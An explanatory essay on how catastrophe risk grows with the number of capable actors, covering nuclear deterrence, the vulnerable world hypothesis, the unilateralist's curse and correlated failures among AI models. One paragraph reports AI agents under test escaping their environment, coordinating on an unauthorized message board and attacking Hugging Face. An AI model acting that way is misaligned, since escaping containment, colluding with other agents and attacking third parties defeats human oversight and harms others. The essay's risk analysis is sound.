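# How catastrophe risk depends on the number of independently capable AI actors

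## What counts as a capable actor, and why might the number matter?

Researchers in international relations, game theory and, more recently, the study of advanced AI have asked whether the world gets more dangerous, less dangerous or neither as more states, firms, groups or machines gain the power to cause a catastrophe. Most of the vocabulary comes from the nuclear age. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Government secrecy makes warheads hard to count. Actors are also hard to count, because it isn't obvious what qualifies as one.

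A catastrophe here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this threshold in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Fifteen percent of everyone now alive is about 1.2 billion people, and Bostrom points out that, as a share of population, this is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately set the threshold well below human extinction. He wanted a level of harm bad enough that even people who dislike surveillance or world government might accept them to avoid it.

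### Who counts

An independently capable actor is a state, firm, group or AI system that can cause a catastrophe by its own decision, without anyone else's consent or help.

The United States, usually counted as one nuclear actor, may have contained several people able to start a nuclear war. Bostrom, citing Daniel Ellsberg's account of American war planning, notes that for a good part of the Cold War the authority to launch apparently extended several levels down the chain of command, and that still more officers had the physical ability to launch without the authority. At one point in the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. If a capable actor is anyone who could have started a nuclear war on their own, the Cold War had more than two, though it is hard to say how many.

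Counting both a firm and the state that governs it can count the same power twice. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading AI company announced a model equal to one million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones (Mitre 2025, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*). Suppose such a model could do catastrophic damage. If the government can both forbid and order its use, the government is the only actor. If the company could act before anyone stopped it, the company counts too. Which case applies depends on law, security and speed, which can't be determined from a list of AI companies.

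Terrorist groups have so far not counted as capable actors because they lacked the means. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. But whether a group is capable depends on the available technology as much as on the group itself. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who work for a year. If they produce one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, they can do terrible damage to a city but are not capable actors in the sense used here. The same team would be capable if it produced a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

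An AI system that acts on its own goals is the most unusual kind of actor. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, lists "artificial entities with agency" as a security problem, separately from nonexperts who gain the means to build weapons of mass destruction. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes AI agents as tools with the power to act on their own, which might augment human actors or even replace them. An agent that does what its operator wants strengthens the operator without adding an actor, whereas an agent that pursues something else adds at least one. A company can run a million copies of one model, which amount to one actor if they all reach the same decisions but could amount to as many as a million if their goals drift apart. Counting the decisions that could go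 differently from one another, regardless of how many bodies, offices or servers are behind each, seems to fit the definition best.

Scholars of international relations mostly avoid all this by counting only the leading powers. A world with one leading power is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with three or more is multipolar. Queen Mary University of London's *The return of major power war* dates the multipolar era from the eighteenth century to 1945, followed by a bipolar era and, after 1990, a unipolar one. Polarity theory, as the Hoover Institution describes it, treats the number of actors as the most important influence on a system's character and stability. The political scientists Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took it as widely accepted that war becomes rarer and less intense as a system moves from two great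 powers to several, though others thought two was the safest number.

Polarity can differ from the number of capable actors. The Cold War stayed bipolar while Britain, France and China built their own nuclear weapons. A footnote in Deutsch and Singer also excludes any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, which is a major omission if the worry is a new destructive technology.

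### Deterrence and the advantage of striking first

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. The usual example is the Cold War, though the usual explanation, that neither superpower dared use the bomb because both had it, is incomplete.

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) argues that a nuclear force deters only if it can survive an attack and still retaliate. A journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads and a missile for each. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were spread over ten bases, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving an attack that size would be on the order of one in a million. The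 force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

An actor has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still retaliate. Where that capability is missing, a first-strike incentive appears, which is whatever an actor gains by attacking now instead of waiting and perhaps being attacked first. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the difference in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960) with the revolver of the Old West. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. Knowing that the other man had the same reason gave each a further one. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain anything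 by drawing first.

Schelling concluded that missile submarines nobody can find are good news, even when they belong to the enemy, because an enemy who is sure of being able to hit back has less reason to shoot early. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely believe the balance became stable once both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike, by the mid-1960s. Before then, American war plans leaned much more toward preemption in a crisis. Some of that stability may have rested on a mistake. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they all were.

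Adding weapons is different from adding actors and can have the opposite effect. In an example of Schelling's, a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate properly, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one. To prevent this retaliation, the attacker must fire a little over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800. Two countries with large arsenals are therefore harder to disarm than two with small ones. Schelling thought the example much too simplified to justify an arms race, which seems right, but it shows that increases in warheads and in capable actors need separate treatment.

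Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear alone could start a war between two sides that both prefer peace, with each side's fear of the other's fear multiplying the chance of attack. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives a numerical version. Each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once, and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. Each side also has some probability P of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness, misjudgment or accident, and both sides know P. A side that holds its fire then expects (1 − P) − 0.5P, and a side that attacks expects 0.5(1 − P), so holding fire is better as long as P is below 0.5.

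At P = 0.2 both sides hold back, and the only danger is the original 0.2 chance of attack on each side. At P = 0.8 both attack immediately. In this model, fear has no effect below a threshold and makes war certain above it. The threshold at which two sane governments attack falls as the reward for a successful surprise attack rises. Schelling gets a gradual spiral by changing the assumptions. If people shoot from nervousness rather than calculation, each side's nervousness increases the other's. Calculating players can also spiral if they have to rely on warning systems that may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. The more a side fears attack, the readier it is to act on a doubtful alarm, which gives the other side more to fear. Real crises presumably involve nerves and false alarms as well as calculation, and real governments don't know each other's P.

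### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's argument starts from the observation that we were lucky atomic bombs are hard to build. They take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any bright science student could have destroyed a city. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) and some are gray (harmful or mixed), but there may also be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

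The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is much like the present world, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. There is also no dependable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. The many actors have the usual wide range of human motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them. "Devastation" refers to the 15 percent or half-of-GDP threshold given earlier.

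Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rough converse called the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which capabilities that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen sees a continuum between the two. Nielsen also notes that whether a cheap recipe for mass destruction exists depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems cope with it. If that is right, the number of capable actors can fall even if no one disarms, because a good enough vaccine would leave some of them unable to cause mass destruction.

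Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, two of which bear directly on the number of capable actors. In Type-1, the "easy bomb", destruction becomes so cheap and simple that the few people who want it can cause it. In Type-2a, destruction can stay so difficult and expensive that only a few great powers are capable of it, but those powers gain reasons to inflict it. Bostrom's example is a Cold War in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect and warheads are fragile enough to knock out in large numbers, so whoever strikes first survives mostly intact.

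Type-1 doesn't quite fit the definition of a capable actor. Someone who builds one bomb at home can destroy a city but not a civilization, so they aren't independently capable in the strict sense. The catastrophe comes from hundreds of such people acting separately, and the risk therefore depends on how many people are able to build a bomb.

Bostrom remarks that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, a handful of such actors is not alarming. Among nine nuclear states, the chance that even one would choose to strike is about nine in a million. If eight billion people had homemade nuclear bombs, the same fraction would mean 8,000 people willing to use them. But this assumes that only a very unusual actor would want to strike. Once ordinary leaders have a reason to strike, such as the belief that a rival is about to, the one-in-a-million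 figure no longer applies, and even two capable actors are cause for alarm.

### Three ways for the count to enter the risk

The number of capable actors can affect the risk through each actor, each pair of actors, and how actors respond to one another.

Each actor has some chance of causing a catastrophe in a given period, which is its per-actor risk. A new actor adds its own risk regardless of what the others do. Type-1 vulnerability works almost entirely this way. Who the new actor is matters a good deal here, because one reckless actor can add more risk than a dozen careful ones.

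Wars usually need two sides, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of actors. With n actors there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, or dyads. Two superpowers make one dyad. Nine nuclear states make 36, and a tenth would add nine more. Most of those pairs have nothing to fight about, and Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. So 36 is better read as the maximum number of two-sided conflicts than as a measure of danger.

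Actors' responses to one another are harder to put in a formula, because they change the risk each actor poses. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, Manhattan Project physicists checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1 percent chance and needed ten more years of study to settle the question. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared a German bomb and might well have gone ahead. The rival would have made them more willing to take the risk, even though the chance of igniting the atmosphere was the same. Bostrom sees the same problem in a race to build superintelligent AI, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful.

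A rival does not always have that effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The size of the catastrophic risk and the capability gap between the countries determine which of four situations they face. In one, racing is the only stable outcome. In another, both countries find it rational to pause. In the other two, the result depends on trust or on the weaker position of one side. By the strategists' account, submarines allowed a rival to make the Cold War safer, because a first strike was less attractive against an opponent who could certainly hit back than against a weak one.

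## How fast does the risk grow if each actor adds its own chance of disaster?

Suppose each capable actor has the same chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. A single actor avoids causing one with probability 1 − p, and all n actors do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe that year is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over t years there are n × t separate chances for a catastrophe, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^(nt). For a given p, the risk depends only on n × t, so nine actors over 50 years carry the same risk as one actor over 450 years.

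If p is 0.1 percent a year, a figure chosen only to make the arithmetic easy, two actors accumulate 100 actor-years over 50 years. The chance of no catastrophe in that time is 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 0.905, so the chance of catastrophe is 9.5 percent. It rises to 36 percent for nine actors, the number of nuclear states today, and to 92 percent for 50.

The risk grows almost in proportion to n at first and then flattens, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. Over the same 50 years, a tenth actor adds about 3 percentage points, while a fifty-first adds only 0.4. The fifty-first actor is as dangerous as the tenth, but it adds less to the total risk because the other 50 would probably cause a disaster without it.

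*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this formula to estimate how long a civilization lasts once many of its members can destroy it. The median time to the first catastrophe is roughly 0.7 divided by n × p. At 0.1 percent per actor per year, the median is about 350 years for two actors, 77 years for nine and 14 years for 50. If the number of actors starts at nine and grows by 2 percent a year, the median falls from 77 years to about 47. The number of nuclear states has grown much more slowly than that, from seven in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981) to nine today.

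Biotechnology could be different. Sotos used the roughly 180,000 authors with at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 as a rough stand-in for the number of people who might be able to exploit some future genetic technique. With that many actors, even a p of one in ten million a year gives a median of about 39 years. The 180,000 is better treated as an illustration than as an estimate, because publishing on genetics is a long way from being able to end a civilization, and a good defense would shrink the number.

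If p stays constant, catastrophe is also certain eventually, even with a single actor. *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) showed that if the risk instead falls by a constant factor each year, the probability of war stays below 1 however long one waits. For example, if nine actors start at 0.1 percent each and every p shrinks by 5 percent a year, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening is about 16 percent. But if the proportional reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability is again 1.

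### Actors or pairs

For wars, it may make more sense to assign the yearly chance to each pair of actors than to each actor. If each pair has a yearly chance q, the risk among n actors over t years is 1 − (1 − q)^(t × n(n−1)/2). The table covers 50 years and uses a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, per actor in one version and per pair in the other.

| Capable actors | Dyads | Risk at 0.1% per actor | Risk at 0.1% per dyad |
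|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 9 | 36 | 36% | 83% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 92% | over 99.99% |

The two versions give the same risk at three actors, where there are as many dyads as actors, and diverge quickly as more actors are added. The gap is even larger if both versions start with the same risk for two actors. Setting q at 0.2 percent gives two rivals the same 9.5 percent risk as in the per-actor version, and nine actors then face a risk of 97 percent instead of 36 percent. Knowing the exact risk of the Cold War would therefore not be enough to calculate the risk in a world of nine powers. We would also need to know whether the risk came from the superpowers separately or from the rivalry between them.

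Nobody knows exactly how dangerous the Cold War was. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) explain in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* why the obvious estimate, one nuclear war in 72 years, is bad. The Second World War began before nuclear weapons existed and ended with only one country holding them, which can't happen again. Several later incidents may have come close to nuclear war. If one of them had led to a large enough war, there might be nobody left to make the estimate.

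Another way to estimate the risk is to break the path to war into steps. Baum and colleagues describe a 2008 model by Hellman of a war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Hellman estimated 0.06 triggering events a year, each with a one-third chance of becoming a full crisis. With no historical data on the last two steps, Hellman gave a range of 10 to 50 percent for the chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, or 1 to 22 percent over 50 years, for one pair of countries and one route to war. The 0.1 percent in the table falls inside the annual range, but the range is so wide that this gives the figure little support.

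Hellman's range also can't be applied to all 36 dyads, because most of them have little to fight about. We have to use the record of interstate war to find out how the risk per dyad changes as the number of states grows, because the algebra doesn't determine it.

### How much safer would each actor have to become?

The formula treats p as fixed, but new actors may change how the existing ones behave. As long as the yearly risks are small, the total is close to n × p, so adding actors lowers it only if p falls faster than 1/n. If the number of actors grows from two to nine, p has to fall below two-ninths of its old value to lower the total. That means a drop of more than about 78 percent, from 0.1 to below 0.022 percent a year. In the pairwise version, going from one dyad to 36 requires a drop of more than 97 percent. Adding a tenth actor to nine requires a much smaller drop, just over 10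 percent per actor, or 20 percent per dyad.

The p in this condition is the average across all actors, including the newcomer. Suppose a third actor with a p of 0.05 percent joins two with a p of 0.1 percent each. Although the newcomer is half as dangerous as each of the others, the total risk falls only if its arrival cuts the risk from each of them by more than a quarter.

Waltz argued that the spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, because deterrence would hold the probability of war near zero. For the total risk to fall, p must fall faster than 1/n. That isn't absurd, but it doesn't follow from states becoming more careful when more of them are armed, because they may not become careful enough. If nine states are each half as likely to start a war as the original two were, the total yearly risk rises from 0.2 to 0.45 percent. If they are each a tenth as likely, it falls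 to 0.09 percent.

In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (1981), the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito modeled how the spread of nuclear weapons affects the chance of war. The paper is the oldest in the short list of attempts to model or quantify that chance that Baum and colleagues found in an extensive search. By *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (1996), Brito and Intriligator were skeptical of the whole formal debate. They argued that to predict whether more nuclear states make deliberate war more or less likely, a model has to predict the size of the change in each state's probability of starting one, not just its direction. They thought this was beyond most models in economics and political science.

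That seems right, and it counts equally against confident pessimists. Someone who multiplies today's p by a larger n also assumes a specific value for the change in p, namely zero.

Brito and Intriligator also thought that accidents and other inadvertent behavior were probably the dominant factor in how proliferation affects the chance of nuclear war. If so, it becomes harder for p to fall fast enough. Fear of retaliation gives a government a reason not to attack, but it does little to stop a faulty sensor from reporting an attack that isn't happening. Baum and colleagues treat false alarms as a separate branch of their model, in which a state launches what it believes is a retaliation and is in fact the first strike. In 1995, for example, Russian forces briefly took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible nuclear missile. (Experts disagree about how close any of these incidents came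 to war.)

Some measures can lower the risk of deliberate war but raise the risk of accidental war. Keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, for example, is supposed to strengthen deterrence but makes an accidental launch more likely. A new nuclear state that puts its forces on high alert could therefore raise the total risk of war even if it made deliberate war less likely.

### Actors that fail together

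The formula also assumes that actors fail independently, which looks doubtful if many of them rely on the same few AI models. Suppose nine governments all hand a dangerous decision to copies of one model, and either every copy fails or none does. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, or 0.1 percent, compared with about 0.9 percent for nine independent actors.

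But when the shared model fails, all nine governments fail at once. The chance of that in any year is 0.1 percent for the nine copies, but 0.001 to the ninth power, or effectively zero, for independent actors. The average number of failures is the same in both cases; correlation only makes them happen together. This is harmless, even helpful, when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. It is dangerous when a catastrophe takes several failures, or when the actors that haven't failed could contain one that has. Two or more of the nine failing in the same year is about 28 times as likely with the shared model as with independent ones.

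*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for a person who faces several decision-makers that all use one model. The person seems to have several chances, but the same mistake can lead every decision-maker to reject them. The important quantity in such cases is the probability that all the models fail together, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates alone.

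Switching to another company's model only partly avoids shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed somewhat more. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures.

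Forecasts show the same pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 already resolved questions about world events to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect correlation, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. If they also overestimated the chance that a rival was about to attack, governments that relied on them could become too alarmed on both sides of a crisis at the same time. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the human forecasters on the platform that supplied the questions, though the test was too weak to rule out a small effect.

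The models in those two studies are no longer new, but later work supports the same conclusion. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. Still, when they grouped five models that produced text in relatively different ways, a majority vote gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

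Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, calculated how much averaging across agents reduces error when their errors are correlated. If N agents have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between them, the variance of their average error is (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ². Adding agents shrinks the first term toward zero but does not change the second. In an experiment with seven models making trading decisions, they measured the part of each model's behavior that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The variance of that part was 0.021 for a single model, and 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged. By that measure, averaging an unlimited number of such models reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent ones.

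The correlation was again higher among more capable models. Whether the correlation did any harm depended on what the models had read. In simulated markets, replacing random traders with AI ones brought prices closer to their true value. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same commentary, which falsely described the asset as worth much less than it appeared. With only AI traders in the market, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Two governments with different models could likewise make the same mistake if both rely on the same poisoned news.

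In the experiment closest to weapons, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents write programs that decide whether to authorize the launch of a missile interceptor. They ran 48 of the programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Programs written by people showed the same tendency to fail together in a 1986 experiment with the same task.

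Correlation reduced the benefit of combining the programs but did not eliminate it. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote among three programs failed on 131, though most groups of three had no failures.

Agents' actions can also become correlated when they communicate. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that investigators identified 1,200 agents that had used an unauthorized message board, 700 of which later joined the attack. Those agents ran on two models. One agent devised a way to extract files, and within hours hundreds were using it. Putting n = 700 into the formula would make no sense here, because the agents' decisions to join were far from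 independent.

None of these experiments measured decisions to start a war, and such decisions could be more or less correlated than exam answers. Even so, the results make independence a poor default assumption for actors that rely on similar AI. Counting governments or companies may overstate both the number of separate chances of disaster and the number of actors left to respond sensibly when one fails.

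### What an average p hides

Real actors don't all have the same p. With unequal risks, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… over all the actors. When the risks are small, using the average p for every actor gives almost the same result. If one of nine actors has a p of 0.9 percent a year and the other eight have a p of zero, the average is 0.1 percent and the 50-year risk is 36 percent, as before.

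The average doesn't show which actor to disarm, however. If one actor poses all the risk, only disarming that actor reduces it. The average also understates the risk badly when some p is large. Sotos gives the extreme case of someone who acquires a civilization-ending technology in order to use it, and so has a p of 1. If the other eight actors are perfectly safe, the average p is one in nine, and the formula gives a 35 percent chance of surviving the year when the real chance is zero.

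In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) accounts for unequal risks by counting, for example, an actor with three times the ordinary risk as three ordinary actors. This works as long as no actor's annual chance of causing a catastrophe is above about 0.1. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to collapse civilization and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the median lifetime of civilization is 231 years. A superintelligent AI with the same annual chance would be the 3,001st actor and would shorten that median by 28 days, which is why Sotos calls it unimportant.

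But this depends on the AI having an ordinary p, or yearly chance of causing disaster. Sotos also considers a malevolent superintelligence with a p of 5 percent, equivalent to about 50,000 of the biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would cut the median time to disaster from 231 years to about 13. Sotos replies that 50,000 dangerous humans will probably exist before such a machine does. That may be true, but it is a forecast about biotechnology and AI that can't be derived from the formula.

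Spreading p around its mean lowers the chance of survival when the spread reflects known differences between actors, but raises it when the spread reflects uncertainty about a single p that all actors share. Sotos wrote that spreading p always lowers the chance of survival, which holds only in the first case. Suppose every actor has the same annual p, which is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 0.19 percent, so the mean is 0.1 percent. For nine actors over 50 years, the risk is about 4 percent at the lower value and 58 percent at the higher one. The average is 31 percent, compared with 36 percent if p were known to be 0.1 percent. For 50 actors, the average is 61 percent, compared with 92 percent.

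## Why can more well-meaning actors still mean more disasters?

An actor can cause a disaster through honest misjudgment as well as through malice or malfunction. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when everyone in a group wants what is best for the world and any one member can act for all, the group acts too often. They called this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, twenty nations are each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet still cools because one goes ahead.

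Something similar may have happened with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one in 1859 when he imported one or two dozen rabbits to Australia for hunting, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

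### How the most optimistic actor decides

Let V be the true value of an act to the world, negative if the act does more harm than good. Each of the N actors sees only V plus its own random error, and acts if the total is above zero. The errors average zero, so no actor is biased toward acting.

If V is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake when its error is larger than −V. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, this happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N actors makes the mistake is 1 − F(−V)^N. This is the formula for independent chances again, except that p now depends on how bad the act is and how noisy the estimates are.

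Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then errs 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one actor errs is 29 percent with two actors, about 50 percent with four, and 82 percent with ten.

A larger group has more information, and the average of its estimates gets closer to the truth as it grows, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting majorities. But the highest estimate, which alone determines whether anyone acts, gets further from the truth. On average, the highest of four estimates is about 1.0 too high and the highest of ten is about 1.5 too high. When V is −1, the most optimistic of ten actors therefore typically sees a harmful act as clearly worthwhile.

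Suppose a state is close to finishing a weapon that everyone else fears, and any of ten governments could destroy the site where it is being built. Each would strike only if it believed the world would be better off. In fact, a strike would start a war somewhat worse than the threat it removed, so V is −1. On average, more than eight of the ten governments judge this correctly and hold back, but the chance that at least one strikes is 82 percent.

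The curse is weaker for acts that are obviously terrible, because the risk depends on how large the harm is relative to the typical error. If V is −2, the chance that at least one of the ten actors strikes falls to 21 percent, and if V is −3, it falls to about 1 percent. This is not very reassuring for decisions about war, where the dangers of striking and of waiting can both be enormous and hard to estimate, which makes the errors large too.

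Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the ten governments' errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they rely on some of the same intelligence, the chance of a strike at V = −1 falls from 82 percent to 54 percent.

### Allowing for being the optimist

This problem is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Experienced bidders respond by bidding less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the same approach here. An actor's choice makes a difference only if nobody else acts, so the actor should ask what the act is probably worth given that all the others considered it and declined.

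In one of the paper's examples, V itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are as before. An actor that sees an estimate of 0.54 should expect the true value to be about 0.27, because half of a high estimate is typically error. If it is the only actor, it should go ahead. But if a second actor would also have acted on an estimate of 0.54 or more and hasn't, its estimate must have been lower, which brings the expected value down to zero. The right threshold is therefore 0.54 for two actors, and it is about 1 for four.

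With four actors and V = −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance of a mistaken act from 50 percent to 9 percent. The higher threshold also prevents some good acts, since with V = +1 it lowers the chance that someone acts from nearly 100 percent to 94 percent.

An actor using this method has to know roughly how many others could act, how noisy everyone's estimates are, and whether the others are correcting too. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. Actors could pool their information instead, but they may not know who the other actors are, the information may itself be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

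The remaining proposal is for actors to keep their own opinions but let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest actor decide, keeps the chance of a mistake at V = −1 at 16 percent however many actors there are. With five actors, a majority vote goes wrong 3 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if any one of them can act alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, as they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

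It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors never developed a capability because they thought using it would be a bad idea. A vote among only those who can act leaves these skeptics out. In the nuclear case, it would exclude every state that could have built a bomb but chose not to. Deferring to national law doesn't solve the problem between nations either, because the nation with the most favorable view of the act is the most likely to allow it.

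Majorities can also be less informative than they look. A comment on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, gives the example of a population in which 90 percent of people take their opinion on some topic from the same guru. Their agreement is then no more informative than the guru's opinion alone.

### Do people already correct for the curse?

The curse applies only to actors who take their own estimates at face value, which no rational actor would do, but rationality does not remove the problem. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or bad, and 15 actors each get a private signal that is right 75 percent of the time. If each actor goes ahead whenever its signal is favorable, a bad act will happen about 99 percent of the time.

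A rational actor would notice that its choice matters only if the other 14 hold back, which suggests that their signals were bad, so it would hold back too. But if everyone reasons this way, holding back reveals nothing about anyone's signal, and the actor might as well trust its own. The best rule they can all follow without communicating is to act on a favorable signal about 15 percent of the time, at random. Even then, a bad act goes ahead 43 percent of the time, and a good one fails to happen 18 percent of the time. If they decide by majority vote instead, both figures are below 2 percent.

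Real people seem to correct too little. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people and three supplementary studies with another 847. The experiments included hypothetical scenarios for elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and games for money with members of the public. Everyone who could force an outcome had the same goal but different information. People often went ahead when the act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

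Baldava's *Unilateralist* simulates the game from the fifth experiment. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one member insists on B. Each member privately receives a hint about where the prize is and is told how reliable the hint is, from 51 to 100 percent. In Baldava's fit to the experimental data, people insisted on B once a hint favoring it was about 76 percent reliable if the prize was one cent, or 80 percent if it was a dollar. Group size made almost no difference to these thresholds.

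Group size should have made a large difference to people's thresholds. By Baldava's approximation, the best threshold is about 75 percent for a group of three, so people in small groups were roughly right. For a group of 40, the best threshold is about 96 percent, but the fitted threshold is only 77 percent. If the prize is in A, a group of 40 wrongly opens B about 90 percent of the time at the lower threshold, compared with about 8 percent at the higher one. The higher threshold would rarely stop the group from opening B when the prize is there, because someone in a group that large will almost always have a hint strong enough to act on.

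Lewis and colleagues also found that people dislike being solely responsible for a bad outcome, and sometimes held back even when acting looked worthwhile. This restraint was usually too weak to prevent the curse, but it did reduce excessive action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A world with a handful of nuclear powers fits those conditions much better than a world with hundreds of capable actors. If governments behave like the participants, which nobody has tested, this restraint would weaken as the number of actors grew.

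### When acting alone is good, and when one refusal is enough

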